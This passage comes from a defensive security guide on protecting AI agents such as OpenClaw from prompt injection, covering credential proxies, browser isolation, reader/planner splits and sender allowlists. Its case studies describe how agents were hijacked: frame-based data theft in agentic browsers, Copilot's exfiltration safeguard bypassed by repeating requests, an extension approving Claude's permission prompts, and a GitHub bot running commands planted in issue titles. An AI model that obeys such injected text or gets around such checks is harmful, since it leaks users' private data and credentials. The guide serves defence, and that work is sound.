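3. The command writes the placeholder into its request as if it were the key, and sends the request to the proxy.
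4. The proxy decrypts the request. Web traffic is normally encrypted all the way to its destination, so OpenClaw first has to make the command trust a certificate that belongs to the proxy.
5. The proxy checks that it issued this placeholder to this command and that the destination is on the key's list. If either check fails, it refuses the request.
6. The proxy swaps the placeholder for the real key, encrypts the request again and sends it on.
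7. The service's response returns through the proxy to the command.

As a last step, a proxy can remove the key from the response, in case the service has repeated it. OpenClaw's proxy does not protect against a permitted host that sends the key back. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a proxy for Docker's agent sandboxes that masks the original value and three common encodings of it, but only for one experimental type of secret. Docker warns that the filter can miss a secret that a service has split across several fields or transformed in some other way. Rahman and Kim exploited the same weakness in their filter for outgoing data.

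The check on the destination makes the placeholder nearly useless to an attacker. If a hijacked agent tries to send it to an attacker through the proxy, the proxy blocks the request. If the agent bypasses the proxy, the attacker receives a string that no service accepts. Redirects don't help either, because OpenClaw's proxy doesn't follow them and checks each new request separately.

Kenney and colleagues tested a similar system sold by their own company, Corvic. They ran code inside its sandbox and searched 20 environment variables and 12 common file locations for a GitHub key. They did not find it, although GitHub still accepted a request as coming from an authenticated user. The key also did not appear in responses from three websites that repeat back whatever a visitor sends, and an unrelated service rejected a request because it had no credentials. All 16 checks had the expected result.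 This is good evidence that the basic mechanism works, but the researchers did not test it with redirects, browser tools or a permitted service under an attacker's control.

One connection failed because the proxy put the key in a request header, but the service required it in the URL and rejected the request. Nothing leaked, but an operator in a hurry might respond to such an error by giving the agent the key directly.

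Proxies can't handle every kind of credential. Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* covers keys for most model providers but not Amazon's cloud keys, because a program uses those to calculate a signature for each request, and swapping in the real key afterwards would not make the signature valid. It also can't cover Google credentials that a program turns into temporary tokens itself. If an operator leaves either type in the sandbox, the agent can read it. OpenClaw's placeholders reach only commands that the Gateway runs itself, not those it runs in a sandbox.

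### Passwords that an agent types into web pages

Browser Use, the open-source agent that Mudryi and colleagues got to reveal credentials, has a setting for entering passwords into login forms. According to Browser Use's *Sensitive Data*, the operator gives each secret a name, such as `x_pass`, and the software removes the real values from text on its way to the model. After the model produces a command to type `x_pass` into a field, the software fills in the real password.

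An operator can make a secret available on every website or only on listed ones. Allowing every website is simpler but dangerous, because a hostile page could include a password field and tell the agent to fill it with `x_pass`. Browser Use also advises operators to turn off image input for the model, since a screenshot might show what the software typed.

Browser Use's newer hosted service requires a list of hosts for each secret. It checks both the frame that contains the field and the page around it, so permission to type a card number on a shop's website doesn't extend to an unrelated form embedded there. But the company warns that once the software has typed a secret, both the page and an agent with low-level access to the browser can read it.

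Password managers can fill in login forms without involving the agent. In 1Password's integration with Claude, the agent requests a login and the user approves it. Claude stops reading the page while 1Password fills in and submits the form, and the password is gone before Claude resumes. Only logins that the user has approved for the current task are available. This is safer than using an ordinary browser profile full of saved passwords, but someone has to be present to approve each request and notice if the site is wrong or compromised. The integration also doesn't support passkeys. 1Password acknowledges that its usual matching of passwords to domains leaves some risk from malicious subdomains and altered pages.

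### Using a key without reading it

Hiding a key prevents an attacker from copying it, but a hijacked agent can still use it. If the proxy adds a valid key to every request to the team's project tracker, it will also add the key to a hijacked agent's request to delete a project. The proxy has the confused deputy problem that Hardy described, because it can check where a request is going but not whether the user or a web page prompted it.

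Developers use SSH keys to log in to servers and upload code. Docker keeps the private key on the user's own machine. Programs in the sandbox can request signatures made with the key but can't read or copy it. A hijacked agent could therefore upload malicious code while it is running, but the attacker can't keep using the key after the operator shuts the agent down.

This is a substantial improvement, because an attacker who controls only the agent has to go through the proxy, which can limit the number and size of requests and record each one. A stolen key can be used from any computer until someone cancels it. But the proxy does little about a key with too many permissions. Kenney and colleagues scored eight risks from 1 to 25 before and after adding their proxy. The risk from pasting a secret into the prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the risk from a key with too many permissions fell only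 from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' own judgements, and their company sells the product, so the small improvement is more believable than the large one.

### How a hidden key can still escape

A proxy that replaces placeholders with real credentials may send them to an attacker if it doesn't tie each one to specific hosts. Anthropic's Managed Agents service has two settings for this. The "limited" setting inserts the credential only in requests to listed hosts, while "unrestricted" inserts it in requests to any host that the agent's network rules permit. If those rules allow the whole internet, a hijacked agent can send the placeholder to the attacker's server, and the proxy will replace it with the real credential on the way. Operators should therefore always set the hosts for each credential, and list as few as possible.

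A permitted host can also expose the key to the agent. For example, a service might repeat the request's headers in an error message, which would put the key into the agent's context. The agent could then send it to any host its network rules allow.

OpenClaw's proxy replaces placeholders in URLs, headers and the request body, which holds content such as the text of a comment. A hijacked agent could therefore post the placeholder as a comment on the tracker. Because the tracker is a permitted host, the proxy would insert the real key, and the agent could then read it in the published comment. Docker's custom secrets prevent this attack by replacing placeholders only in headers that the operator has chosen. Operators who can choose where substitution happens should allow it only in the header that the service uses to check the key.

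### Scope, lifetime and rotation

Some keys will leak anyway, but the operator can limit the harm in advance by narrowing each key's scope, the set of actions and data it gives access to. Kenney and colleagues recommend separate credentials for reading and writing, so that an agent that only looks things up can't change anything. A narrow scope restricts an attacker who hijacks the agent as well as one who steals the key.

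The proxy can restrict the agent's access further if the service's own permissions are too broad. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, for example, Anthropic sends all GitHub traffic through a proxy that rejects attempts to delete branches and serves API requests only for the repositories attached to the session, even though the user's GitHub credential may allow much more.

A key's lifetime is how long it works. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, contrasts fixed credentials that last for an agent's whole session with temporary tokens that expire automatically. A one-hour token is useless to an attacker who checks their server's logs the next morning. It gives less protection against a program that uses each stolen token within seconds, so a short lifetime can't make up for a broad scope.

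Rotation means replacing a key and cancelling the old one. Operators should do it regularly, and immediately after a suspected leak. Only cancelling a key with the service that issued it makes every copy useless, because deleting the visible copy can leave others in place. Chen and colleagues found that after developers removed exposed secrets from 107 code repositories, the secrets survived in more than 50 independent copies of those projects.

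A proxy makes it easier to rotate keys because the operator updates them in only one place, but the change may not take effect immediately. Docker's proxy can fetch a key from a password manager and caches it for 55 minutes by default. Nous Research's proxy loads new keys when it restarts. It also has a command that replaces all the placeholders, which is useful if one leaks, but the command doesn't change the real keys.

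Keeping every key in one place also gives attackers a more valuable target. Kenney and colleagues cite a June 2024 incident in which Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected unauthorised access to secrets its users had stored there and advised them to replace their keys. Operators who use a proxy or a shared store need a list of the keys in it so that they can cancel them all quickly.

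### Moving the team assistant's key

Suppose the team's assistant needs the project tracker only to look up task statuses. The team should start by creating a new key, because copies of the old one may already be in transcripts, logs and sandbox folders. The new key should give read-only access to one project and, if the tracker supports it, expire after about a month.

If the team uses OpenClaw's proxy, it saves the new key as a protected secret and allows only the tracker's host to receive it. Once the assistant can look up a task with the new key, the team cancels the old one in the tracker's settings and deletes the file. OpenClaw's audit command can find plaintext keys left in its main settings files, but the team should also search the project notes, where someone may have pasted the key.

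However, OpenClaw's placeholders work only for commands that run outside its sandbox, and those commands may also be able to read the Gateway's files, including the credentials in the inventory above. For a job as small as looking up tasks, a separate tool is probably better. It would hold the key under a different user account or on another machine, and offer the assistant a single action. Someone would have to write and maintain the tool, but the assistant would need neither the key nor general access to the tracker.

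With either arrangement, the attacker can no longer use the instructions planted on the supplier's page to get the key from the folder. Those instructions can still cause the assistant to look up tasks and send the results and the project notes to the attacker.

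## Keeping private data and logged-in accounts apart from untrusted pages

A proxy can hide an API key from an agent because the agent can use the key without seeing it. The operator can't hide emails, customer records or the team's project notes this way, because the agent has to read them to answer questions about them. But the operator can make sure that an agent working on this data doesn't also read untrusted pages.

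### How agents get around the same-origin policy

Browsers have kept websites apart since 1995 with the same-origin policy, which prevents code on one site from reading another site's pages. This lets someone safely have their bank open in one tab and a malicious site in the next. Two pages have the same origin only if their URLs share the same scheme (such as https), host name and port number. The policy also covers frames, which are pages embedded in other pages, as many adverts are.

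The same-origin policy restricts code but not people, so a user who copies text from one site and pastes it into another doesn't violate it (Wang, Chen and colleagues, *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, 2026). A browsing agent reads and types much as a user does, so it can carry data between sites in the same way, even when it is following a web page's instructions instead of the user's.

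In early 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington tested how far seven browsers with built-in or added agents let an agent on one site read data from another. For *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026), they put test pages on two domains, each with a different fact about someone named Alice. One page said that Alice liked cats and contained a frame from the other domain that said she liked horses. If an agent on the first page mentioned horses when asked which animals Alice liked, it had read across the boundary between the domains. Similar tests covered open tabs, text fields and past chats.

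| Agent | Reads a frame from another site | Reads another site's open tab | Types into pages when the user asks | Recalls past chats in a new tab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | Yes |
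| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Only through chat memory | With permission | Yes |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

The first four agents can read another site's content and type it into a page, and an attacker needs both abilities. In the attack that Roesner and Kohlbrenner built, a user asks for a summary of a page that contains a frame from another site and injected instructions. The agent includes the frame's content in its summary and enters the summary into a form on the page, which automatically sends it to the attacker. This worked on Atlas in Agent Mode. It also worked in the opposite direction, with the frame stealing from the page around it. This reverse attack is more worrying because sites with private data usually don't load fully inside a stranger's page, but many show adverts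 in frames. The University of Washington compares it to an advert on an email site taking information from the user's emails.

Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome also read passwords that the page displayed as dots. For Chrome, Claude and Comet, the researchers showed that the conditions for the attack existed, but they had no working injection and hadn't set out to develop a sophisticated one. They also couldn't always tell whether an agent was unable to do something or unwilling, and a cleverer injection might persuade an unwilling agent.

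OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack. Perplexity declined it too, and Anthropic and Firefox did not respond. Roesner described good exchanges with Google, Microsoft and Brave.

Wang and colleagues then tested Atlas with complete attacks. In each run, the agent did a task on an imitation of a private page, such as an inbox or an insurance account, and then visited a page with injected instructions while the private data was still in its interaction history. Atlas wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted into the hostile page in 99 of 150 runs. The two pages were never open in the same frame, so hiding frames from the agent would not have helped.

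An agent can leak private data even without an attacker. Wang and colleagues asked BrowserOS, an open-source browser with an agent, to summarise a page and write the summary into a text box on it. When the page contained a frame from another site, the agent copied the frame's private data into the box every time. They saw no such leaks when the agent visited the two sites one after the other and neither contained an injection.

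### A browser with no personal logins

The simplest separation is to give the agent its own browser profile. A profile is the folder where a browser keeps its history, saved passwords and cookies, including session tokens. If the agent's profile contains no personal logins, a hijacked agent that opens the user's webmail finds only a login page.

According to OpenClaw's *Browser profiles*, the agent uses the `openclaw` profile by default, which is separate from the user's own browser. Two alternatives, `user` and `chrome`, connect the agent to the user's real, signed-in Chrome. With `user`, someone at the computer has to accept a prompt when the agent first connects. The `chrome` profile omits this prompt so that people can use it from their phones while away from the desk. If the agent is hijacked while they are away, it has access to their accounts and nobody is watching the screen.

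An operator can also undo the separation by accident. On a Mac, OpenClaw can copy chosen cookies from a personal profile into the agent's. This saves logging in again, but a copied session token gives the agent the same access as a login. Browser sync and password managers can also bring in personal accounts, so OpenClaw recommends turning them off in the agent's profile. Even without these features, a dedicated profile accumulates logins as people sign in to sites to complete tasks.

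A profile separates only what the browser stores. An agent that also has a shell can still open the user's documents or the folder that holds their personal browser profile. So for an agent shared by a company's staff, OpenClaw recommends a dedicated machine, virtual machine or container with its own operating-system account. It also recommends not signing that environment in to personal Apple or Google accounts. This takes more work to set up and maintain, but it protects files as well as website accounts.

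Browsing while logged out goes further, because the agent uses no accounts, not even its own. Playwright, a tool that lets programs control a browser, has an isolated mode in which every session starts without saved state. Atlas's Agent Mode can load the generic version of a page instead of the user's personalised one, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner had to switch it to a "logged in" setting for their tests. That setting persists, so a user who turns it on for one task has to remember to turn it off afterwards.

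Logged-out browsing is enough for much ordinary research, such as comparing public prices or reading documentation. It also stops an attacker from using the agent to change a setting or send a message from the user's account. But it doesn't remove private data from the agent's context. If the user has pasted a customer's details into the chat, or the agent has just read the project notes, an attacker can still use a hostile page to ask the agent for them.

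### A reader and a planner

An operator can keep private data out of that context by dividing the work between two agents. The reader sees web pages but has no secrets or tools. The planner has the tools and the private data but never sees a page. Willison (2023) proposed this design in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, with an ordinary program, the controller, passing material between the two models. Willison's example is an email, but the steps are the same for a supplier's web page:

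1. The user asks for a summary of the page, and the controller gives the request to the planner.
2. The planner issues a command to fetch the page and store it under the name `$VAR1`.
3. The controller fetches the page and tells the planner only that `$VAR1` is ready.
4. The planner asks for a summary of `$VAR1`, and the controller sends the page's text to the reader.
5. The controller stores the reader's summary as `$VAR2`, again without showing it to the planner.
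6. The planner issues a command to show `$VAR2` to the user, and the controller displays the summary.

Instructions on the page can take over the reader, but the reader can't open a file or contact a server. The planner handles only the names of the variables, so the instructions never reach it. This design stopped every reworded attack in Rahman and Kim's tests.

The protection depends on what the planner is allowed to read, and Willison's rule is that it must never receive unfiltered text from the model that reads untrusted pages. OpenClaw recommends a simpler arrangement, in which a reader with few or no tools summarises untrusted content for the main agent. This keeps the raw page away from the main agent, but a hijacked reader can put new instructions in the summary, and the main agent will read them. A fluent summary may even disguise them as part of the task, as Rahman and Kim's reworded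 pages did.

An answer in a fixed format is much safer. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe an assistant that finds this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate reader examines each file and answers only yes or no to whether it is an invoice. A malicious file could be included by mistake, but a "yes" can't carry an instruction to send other files to an attacker. The controller has to check each answer and reject anything but yes or no, because a hijacked reader can't be relied on to keep to the format.

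| What the reader returns | What a hijacked reader can do |
|---|---|
| A summary that the planner reads | Give the planner new instructions |
| Text in a variable that the planner can't read | Change what the user sees or what a message contains |
| A number, a choice from a list, or yes or no | Give a false answer |

False answers can still do harm. If a shop's page shows the wrong price, the planner may buy the wrong product without receiving any instruction from the page. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured this by letting the attacker dictate everything a model produced after it had read untrusted text. Between 4.6% and 6.8% of the attacks succeeded against a split agent whose reader could return only restricted values, such as numbers and choices from a list. Some of the attacks aimed to make the agent take a harmful action, so this is not a rate of data theft.

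Text that the planner can't read carries a different risk, because it may contain private data. Suppose the planner has the reader draft a reply to a supplier, using both the supplier's page and the team's notes. A hijacked reader can put the team's budget in the draft, and the planner will send it unseen. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026), a mathematical analysis of such agents, assumes that an attacker can make the reader's answer depend on anything the planner passes to it, including secrets. The reader should therefore never receive private data along with an untrusted page. CaMeL, a later system from Google DeepMind, checks at each step of a plan that data goes only to permitted places. Willison credits it with fixing a flaw in the original two-model design.

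Browsing is hard for a planner that can't see web pages, because the next click usually depends on what the page shows. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a planner that writes its entire plan before the agent opens any page. The plan includes yes-or-no questions for the component that reads the pages, such as whether the browser has reached the login page, and says what to do in each case. It must also cover cookie banners and failed clicks, because the planner can't revise the plan when they occur.

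### Chrome's origin sets

Google has built a looser form of separation into Chrome, which Parker (2025), of the Chrome security team, describes in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*. For each task, Chrome is meant to keep one list of sites that the agent may only read and another of sites where it may also click and type. An agent buying ingredients for a recipe might be able to read the recipe site and to read and use the grocery shop's site, but have no access to the user's webmail.

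When the agent tries to open a site that isn't on either list, a separate model judges whether the site is relevant to the task. That model doesn't receive the text of web pages, so a page can't inject instructions into it directly. Chrome doesn't show the agent the content of frames from unlisted sites. Chrome also requires any URL that the agent composes itself to be a known public address, much as OpenAI does with its index.

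The lists would stop a recipe site from sending the agent to collect the user's emails, if the relevance check works. But they don't separate the sites that a task needs from each other. If the user asks the agent to fill in a supplier's order form using details from an email, the agent must be able to read the inbox and type on the supplier's site. A hostile supplier could then ask for other emails too.

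Google's first version was also simpler than the full design and tracked only the sites where the agent could act. About two months after Parker's post, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Gemini in Chrome still read frames from another site. They also questioned how reliably Chrome can decide which sites are relevant when an attacker is trying to influence it.

Other researchers have proposed stricter ways to restore the same-origin policy. The security firm Trail of Bits, in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), recommends that developers extend the policy to agents. Wang and colleagues built SOPGuard, which records the site each piece of data came from and asks the user before the agent writes it on a different site. It stopped all the leaks in their own benchmark and slowed the browser by only 2% to 6%.

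However, separating public from private data by website is crude, because a single shop page can contain the shop's own text, a stranger's review and the last digits of the user's saved card. An agent that posts the user's account details in a public review has leaked them without leaving the site. When Zverev and colleagues tested SOPGuard with attacks that included leaks like this and unwanted actions, between 53% and 73% succeeded.

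Their own system, SPIDES, labels parts of a page as private or untrusted and hides them until the agent needs them. In tests, it blocked every attack and still completed between 67% and 86% of ordinary tasks, depending on the model. But the owners of trusted websites have to add the labels, and the person running an agent can't do this for them. The tests also assumed that users always recognise an unsafe request for approval, whereas real users often click through such requests.

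### Tasks that need both sides

Separation is most limiting when a task needs both private data and the open web. If a user wants to know which of three suppliers fits the team's budget, a reader agent can return each price as a number, and the planner can compare the prices with the team's private notes. But a few numbers aren't enough to judge which supplier's returns policy suits the team best. One agent would have to read the policies and the notes together, which a strict split prevents.

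The user can do it instead by reading the summaries and asking the planner a follow-up question. This is slower and safe only if the user writes the question in their own words, because text pasted from a summary can carry an injection to the planner as easily as text that arrives automatically. A hijacked reader could also write a summary that tricks the user into copying private data to an attacker's site.

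Willison calls the two-model design "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build, worse to use, and loses its protection if one mistake lets untrusted text reach the planner. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept the loss of flexibility. They doubt that an agent for arbitrary tasks can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, and suggest building agents that do particular jobs within fixed limits. For an operator, that probably means giving separate agents the jobs that are unsafe to combine and leaving the rest as they are. For example, one agent could do nothing but summarise public pages, which requires no planner, while a second only answers questions about the notes and so needs no browser.

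Even a well-designed split can leak a little through the planner's choices. *AgentTell* (2026) examined 9,760 browsing sessions with six models for cases where an agent's behaviour on one site revealed what it had learned on another. The sites contained no injected instructions, and the same-origin policy remained intact. For example, if an agent knows the team's budget and opens only products below £500, the shop can guess the limit. Withholding the budget from the agent that chooses the products would prevent this, but it would then choose worse products.

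### Memory as a bridge between sessions

An agent's saved memory can carry data between sessions that the operator has kept apart. Near the end of their tests, Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked Comet which animals Alice liked, and it listed seven from pages it had visited earlier. An agent handling real data could read a customer's record on Monday, save a note about it, and still have that note on Tuesday when it opens a hostile page in a logged-out browser.

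An attack can also take effect later, through the agent's memory. Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe a phishing site that imitates the user's bank and lists a false phone number. The agent may recognise the site as fake at the time, but when the user asks for the bank's number weeks later, it may find the false one in its memory with no record of its source. Roesner says some of the agents mixed information from different sites, probably because they were revising and compressing their memories.

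Injected instructions can persist in the same way. Gadgil and colleagues, in work from July 2026 listed by the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab, planted instructions in agents' memory files and found that these could be used to attack both the current session and later ones. The attacks' success depended on the system, the model and the attacker's goal.

In Dongol's computer-checked proofs, an agent is safe only if it gives up its ability to send messages before it reads anything untrusted. If the modeled agent instead reads an untrusted email, then gives up the sending tool, and only then opens a secret, that secret is safe. Anything the agent remembers from an earlier session is not, because injected instructions can act while it still has the tool. The guarantee covers attacks in which each injected instruction triggers a single tool call.

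The browsing agent should therefore have no long-term memory, or have its own memory that no agent with private data reads. OpenClaw also has tools that let one agent read another's past sessions, so agents with private data should be blocked from reading the browsing agent's transcripts. Another tool lets one agent send messages to another, and OpenClaw advises operators to deny it to any agent that handles untrusted content. Otherwise, a hijacked browsing agent could use it to message the planner.

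The team could replace its assistant with two. One would answer questions from the project notes and have no web tools. The other would look things up in a fresh, logged-out browser and have no access to the workspace. But if both work in the same chat channel, instructions from a web page can still reach the notes assistant, because it reads recent messages for background and those include the web assistant's summary of the supplier's page. The team would need to give the web assistant its own channel or stop the notes assistant from reading the web assistant's posts.

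## Restricting who can make the agent browse

Splitting the team's assistant in two limits what a hostile page can reach, but the team still has to decide who may give orders to either assistant. OpenClaw advises operators to decide this first and to rely on the model's judgement last. In its makers' experience, most failures happen because "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked", not because of a clever exploit. Trigger authorisation deals with such cases by checking the sender before the model receives the message.

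### How OpenClaw checks a message

OpenClaw has separate rules for direct messages and group chats. Its *Access control and allowlists* describes four policies for direct messages. Operators can turn these messages off, accept them from anyone, accept them only from listed people, or keep the default, pairing.

Under pairing, an unknown person who writes to the agent gets an eight-character code in reply. The operator approves or dismisses the request, and the person's text doesn't reach the model until the operator approves it. According to OpenClaw's *Pairing*, a code expires after an hour, and only three requests can wait at once for each chat account. The cap stops strangers from flooding the operator with requests, but three strangers could keep a new colleague waiting for up to an hour.

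If an OpenClaw installation has no owner and the operator approves someone from the command line, OpenClaw automatically makes that person the owner, who can change settings and approve commands. In the graphical control panel, making someone the owner is a separate choice. An operator who uses the command line should therefore set up their own account before letting in a colleague.

Approval for direct messages doesn't include group chats, which have their own checks. Suppose a contractor in the team's group chat asks the assistant to summarise a supplier's page. OpenClaw handles the message in this order:

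1. It checks that the group is one the operator has allowed.
2. It checks whether the contractor may use the assistant there. The operator can admit every member of the group or only listed people.
3. If the operator requires a mention, it checks that the message names the assistant or replies to it. A reply counts as a mention, but it doesn't exempt the contractor from the check on senders.
4. It adds the message to the group's session, the running conversation that the model receives as context.
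5. The model works on the request with whatever tools the operator has given this agent.

A message that fails any of the first three checks doesn't start a task. The list of senders provides most of the security. The mention requirement keeps the assistant from reacting to every remark in a busy chat, but a hostile member can meet it by typing the assistant's name.

A bug in the software that checks that list can let the wrong people through. GitLab's *CVE-2026-32006* (2026) describes a bug in one version of OpenClaw's connection to BlueBubbles, a bridge to Apple's iMessage, that let someone the operator had approved only for direct messages also pass the check on group senders. The list also depends on identifying people correctly. OpenClaw can match senders by name on several chat services, but it classes this setting as dangerous. People can choose their own display names on many services,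 so a stranger could copy a permitted one.

### Separate sessions and separate tools

By default, all direct messages to an OpenClaw agent share one session. This suits a single owner who starts a conversation on a laptop and continues it on a phone. But if several people can message the agent, one person's messages become part of the context for another's request. A hostile page the agent read for one person could also affect the next person's task.

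Operators can give each sender a separate session for each chat service. In May 2026, OpenClaw's command-line setup turned on separate sessions unless the operator had chosen otherwise, but by September it left the default, a shared session, in place. An operator who followed the older guide should check the setting. OpenClaw's audit command recommends separate sessions when it detects several people sending direct messages.

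Separate sessions keep conversations private, but they don't give each person separate permissions. If five people can write to an agent that can open the project folder, any of them can ask it to do so. OpenClaw tells operators to treat all permitted senders as sharing the agent's full authority. Someone given access only to look up prices can therefore ask for anything the agent can do.

An operator who wants to give some people less access can run a second agent with fewer tools. OpenClaw recommends reserving the browser, the web search and fetch tools, and the command shell for trusted agents. For example, the whole company could chat with an agent that has none of these tools, while only a short list of people could use the one that browses. This arrangement works for colleagues who broadly trust each other. For people who might attack one another, OpenClaw calls for separate installations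 with their own credentials, ideally under different operating-system accounts or on different machines.

### Whose words reach the model

A sender list controls who can start a task, but text from people who aren't on it can still enter the context once a task begins. Suppose the client's representative isn't on the list and posts a message with instructions for the assistant, which doesn't start a task. Later, an employee who is on the list replies to that message and asks the assistant what it thinks. The employee passes every check, and OpenClaw includes the client's message in the context because the employee's reply quotes it.

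OpenClaw calls this second matter context visibility, and operators can set it separately for each channel or conversation:

| Setting | What the model receives besides the request | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| `all` (the default) | Quoted messages, earlier messages in the thread and details of forwarded ones, whoever wrote them | The client's instructions reach the model |
| `allowlist` | The same kinds of text, but only from permitted senders | OpenClaw removes the client's message |
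| `allowlist_quote` | As above, plus one message that the user explicitly quotes | The client's instructions reach the model |

OpenClaw doesn't consider it a security flaw when a stranger's quoted text reaches the model, unless the reporter also shows a way past one of its boundaries. This is reasonable for a private group of friends. But in a channel with outsiders, the default leaves a gap that an operator could easily miss, because the sender list appears to be working.

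The strictest setting makes the agent less useful, since it can't help with a thread if it can't read half the messages. The setting also doesn't filter out a stranger's words that an employee pastes into a new message, the web pages that the agent opens, or the text of automatic link previews.

### What a sender list prevents

Strangers who aren't on the operator's list of people who can make the agent browse can't instruct it directly, so they can't simply ask for the project notes. They also can't tell it which page to open or retry an attack whenever they like.

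Taking away the attacker's retries matters a great deal, because even an attack that rarely works can succeed if it is repeated enough. An attacker who can message the agent could make 100 attempts in an afternoon, improving the wording after each answer. If they can only plant instructions on a web page, they have to wait for a permitted user to send the agent there, and if the attack fails, they may learn only that the secret didn't arrive.

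An attacker who has to wait for a permitted user can still succeed, because that user can start the attack without knowing it. Willison's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* quotes an example from the security team at the browser maker Brave, in which someone signed in to their bank or email could lose money or private data just by asking for a summary of a Reddit post. This user is allowed to make the agent browse, and the request is the kind of task the agent is meant to do. The attacker can also shorten the wait by emailing a permitted user a link to the malicious page under some pretext.

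A shorter list reduces this exposure but doesn't remove it. If 20 people each ask the assistant to read two pages a day, it opens 200 pages in a five-day week, compared with 50 for five people and ten for one. A shorter list also leaves fewer chat accounts that an attacker could steal and use to give the assistant orders.

### Links that carry a prompt

An attacker can also make a request appear to come from a permitted user. Many AI services support links that open the assistant with a question already in the text box. *Reprompt* (2026), by the security firm Varonis, used such a link to attack the personal version of Microsoft Copilot. When the victim clicked it, Copilot ran the attacker's prompt in the victim's signed-in session, as if the victim had typed it.

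Copilot's safeguard against sending out private data covered only the first web request, so the researchers got past it by telling Copilot to do everything twice. The attacker's server then answered each request with a new instruction, and Copilot went on to reveal the user's name, their location and a summary of their last conversation. Closing the chat didn't stop the theft. Microsoft had fixed the flaw by the time The Hacker News (2026) reported it in January. The enterprise version, Microsoft 365 Copilot, was not affected, although Varonis later found a related flaw there called SearchLeak.

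Varonis also found a second way to start the personal version of Copilot from a link, described in *CoSnitch* (2026). The usual part of the link only filled in the text box, but an undocumented addition made Copilot run the prompt as soon as the page loaded. The prompt could then have Copilot search any email account or cloud storage that the victim had connected. Varonis reported this in December 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in August 2026. Varonis saw no sign that anyone had used it in a real attack.

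In both cases, an outsider wrote the prompt and a permitted user's click started it, so a sender list would have approved the request. The missing rule was that a link may fill in the prompt box but only the user can submit the text. Microsoft had to make that change itself. An operator who builds their own agent can enforce the same rule or leave out prompt links altogether. With the rule in place, users still have to read the text before they press Enter.

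### Browser extensions that pose as the user

The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) describes BragJack, an attack in which a browser extension (an add-on such as an ad blocker) takes over the browser's built-in assistant. In the products that the security company Forever Security tested, the part of the assistant inside the browser accepts commands from only one trusted web page, such as perplexity.ai for Comet. Extensions aren't supposed to control the browser itself, but they can alter web pages. The researchers' extension used two common permissions to insert its own code into the trusted page and send commands from there.

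The extension could direct the agent in Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and Claude's Chrome extension. It couldn't direct the agent in Chrome, but it could read files on the computer and switch on the camera and microphone. Google fixed the Chrome flaw in January 2026, and Microsoft fixed the Edge flaw in July. The findings for the other three products come from Forever Security's own account. The researchers demonstrated the attack but had not seen criminals use it.

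The same company tested an extension against Dispatch, a feature for sending tasks from a phone to Claude's desktop program. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026), Dispatch also accepted tasks from any signed-in session on Claude's website. The extension used such a session to ask Claude to install a software package. Claude held off at first because the package was unfamiliar, but installed it after a second message in the user's name.

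Claude also asked for permission before acting, but the request appeared on the web page that the extension controlled, and the extension clicked "Allow". An approval step protects the agent only if the software that sent the task can't also approve it. Anthropic told the researchers in October that it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of that month. In early November, the researchers said the attack still worked.

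In both attacks, the extension started the agent, and all the user had done was install the extension. Limiting which extensions people can install would have stopped both attacks, provided the limit also covered updates, because an attacker who takes over a developer's account can release a malicious update to a legitimate extension. The simplest way for an operator to apply this limit is to give the agent its own browser profile with no extensions. Anyone who doesn't need Dispatch should turn it off.

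### Emails, timers and other automatic starts

Some agents start work without a person asking them to. For example, OpenClaw can start an agent for each new message in a Gmail account by using a webhook (a message that one program automatically sends another when something happens). Anyone who knows the email address can then start the agent and supply the text it reads, even if the operator has restricted who can reach the agent by chat.

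OpenClaw gives each email its own session, but the agent keeps its usual tools and access to files, so it matters which agent the email starts. As with web pages, the safest choice is a separate reader agent with few tools. The operator has to restrict the reader's messages to other agents explicitly, because OpenClaw allows them by default and treats an empty list of permitted pairs as permission for all pairs.

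A scheduled job starts the agent without a message from anyone. For example, the team might have its assistant check a supplier's prices every morning. An attacker who gains control of that page can try different wording each day, which restores some of the retries that the sender list prevented. A hijacked agent might also create its own jobs. OpenClaw has a tool for this, and the jobs continue after the original conversation ends. OpenClaw advises operators to deny the tool to any agent that handles untrusted content, so that a hijacked agent can't schedule more jobs. For jobs like the price check, operators can use an agent that has no private data and returns only the price.

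### A bot that answered everyone: the Cline incident

Bots that process public submissions have to accept text from strangers. Cline is an open-source coding assistant developed on GitHub, where anyone with an account can report a problem by opening an "issue". In December 2025, its developers added a bot, powered by Claude, to read and respond to each new issue. Khan (2026) explains in *Clinejection* that they changed a setting to let people without permission to edit the project start the bot. They also gave it a command shell and tools for writing files and fetching web pages.

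The bot's instructions included the title of the issue, so a stranger could put a command there. Khan tried this on a copy of the project, and Claude Opus 4.5 ran the planted command in every attempt. The same model let through only about 1% of attacks in Anthropic's test of its browser extension. The bot had none of the extension's safeguards, and it received the stranger's words as part of its instructions instead of as a page to read.

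The bot could directly reach only one secret, a key for using Claude. But GitHub's system let the bot's job leave files in a cache of reusable files, and a nightly job used those files to publish new versions of Cline. An attacker who tampered with them could run code in the nightly job and steal the tokens for publishing software under Cline's name.

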